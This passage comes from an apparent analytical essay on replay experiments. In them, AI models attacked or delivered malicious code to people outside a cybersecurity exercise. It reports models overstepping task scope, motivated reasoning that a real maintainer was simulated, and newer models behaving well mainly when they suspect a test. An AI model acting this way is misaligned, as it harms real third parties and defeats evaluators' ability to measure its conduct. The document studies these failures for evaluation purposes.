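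In separate branches, the team gave the model the same edited summaries and asked about the situation instead of letting it work. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So if "had it known" means "had it been able to say so when asked", the defence fails, because the model had that information and attacked anyway.

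The defence might still hold if "known" means that the model would treat the maintainer as real while it worked. The evidence on this point concerns the model's reasoning, and it is unfavourable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this question, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file in their projects. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the correct year. All the bad arguments the team found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The longer an attack went on, the more often the model called the maintainer simulated, though in 18 of 25 replays another model judged that the new evidence made a real maintainer more likely.

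The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training records and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, assuming that Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as real also means assuming that part of what made it attack was absent.

Other models had the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its conduct.

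The 100% from these replays doesn't conflict with the 1 in 43 from the original runs, because the original runs started at the beginning of the exercise, while the replays started after a model had already spent a long time preparing this attack. Anthropic's replays, for which Kumari reports 83%, also started from a chosen point in the transcript. A claim that Mythos 5 "would have attacked" is therefore incomplete without a starting point.

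### Two zeros that mean different things

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour went beyond one transcript. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason in its reasoning when it didn't.

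| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

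A frequency theorist has to give Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 the same score of zero. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so an easier target or a more capable version might change the result. Its score is therefore some evidence that its capability is limited, but hardly any evidence that it is disposed to respect the rules.

The problem of the third pharmacy arises with Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. In Choi's terms, their results suggest that the newer models are disposed to leave outsiders alone when the situation looks like a test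 of conduct, but don't establish what they are disposed to do when it doesn't.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. The attacks were still outside its assigned task, even if everything was simulated.

### Anthropic's replays of its own incidents

Anthropic had faced the same question before AISI published its investigation. In July it said that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

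During the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 clearly labelled what it saw as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model had the ability to recognise a real system, but the context of the task kept it from using that ability. This is a plausible example of an intrinsic mask, because much of that context was the model's own earlier work. Choi would say that the model can recognise real systems when it sees each piece of evidence on its own, but mostly can't in the middle of a long task.

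The position of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between, and in none without the reminder. A company that tested the reminder only in the last position would greatly overestimate how long it works.

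Anthropic said the internal research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, each of which covered up to ten further actions. The replays didn't measure how closely its successive decisions were correlated, so they don't show whether it would have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely.

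Researchers then varied the evidence. The model never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. So stopping depended on evidence that the situation was real, although the evidence the model actually encountered was rarely enough. When they began its reasoning with a neutral statement as a control, the model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% with no statement. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that inserting any text can change the result.

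### What a replay is evidence for

A frequency theorist can accept all these numbers. The model attacked in all 25 runs from this summary with these 16 clarifications. That gives her a count over a well-defined class, which she can report without making any claim about July.

Someone who holds the conditional view will treat the same count as evidence that, in July, Mythos 5 would have attacked even if its summary had contained the clarifications. This assumes that the replays differ from the original occasion only in the clarifications and the random draws. Beckers's argument covers the draws. But the researchers had also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in every version, including the one with no clarifications, and the replays used a simulator instead of the internet. Because these changes apply to all the replays, a comparison between two sets of replays is more trustworthy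 than the rate in either set. Anthropic is also most confident in its comparisons between conditions.

Even a comparison between test conditions can mislead if the model recognises the test. A model that has decided everything in front of it is invented will ignore a note stating that the maintainer is real, so its attack rate will be the same with and without the note. Mythos 5 showed this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because of this problem, but they had two reasons to think disbelief didn't explain Mythos 5's results. Only 9% of its replays showed it considering whether its tools' responses were simulated, and when asked after it had received several of the clarifications, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Neither finding rules out a doubt that the model never expressed.

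Mythos 5 had also already attacked a real person's project. Its replays only have to help explain that attack, so it matters less if they were imperfect imitations. For Opus 5.5 there is no real attack to explain, so the replays alone have to show how it would behave outside a test. Good behaviour from a model that often suspects it is being tested can't show that, however many times the researchers run the replays.

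Misbehaviour in a simulation is harder to dismiss, because a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated can still endanger real people when it confuses the two. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure for real internal work, where a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the traffic, or about one case in 130. Their recommendation that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence, even when the model has said that it is in a simulation, therefore seems right.
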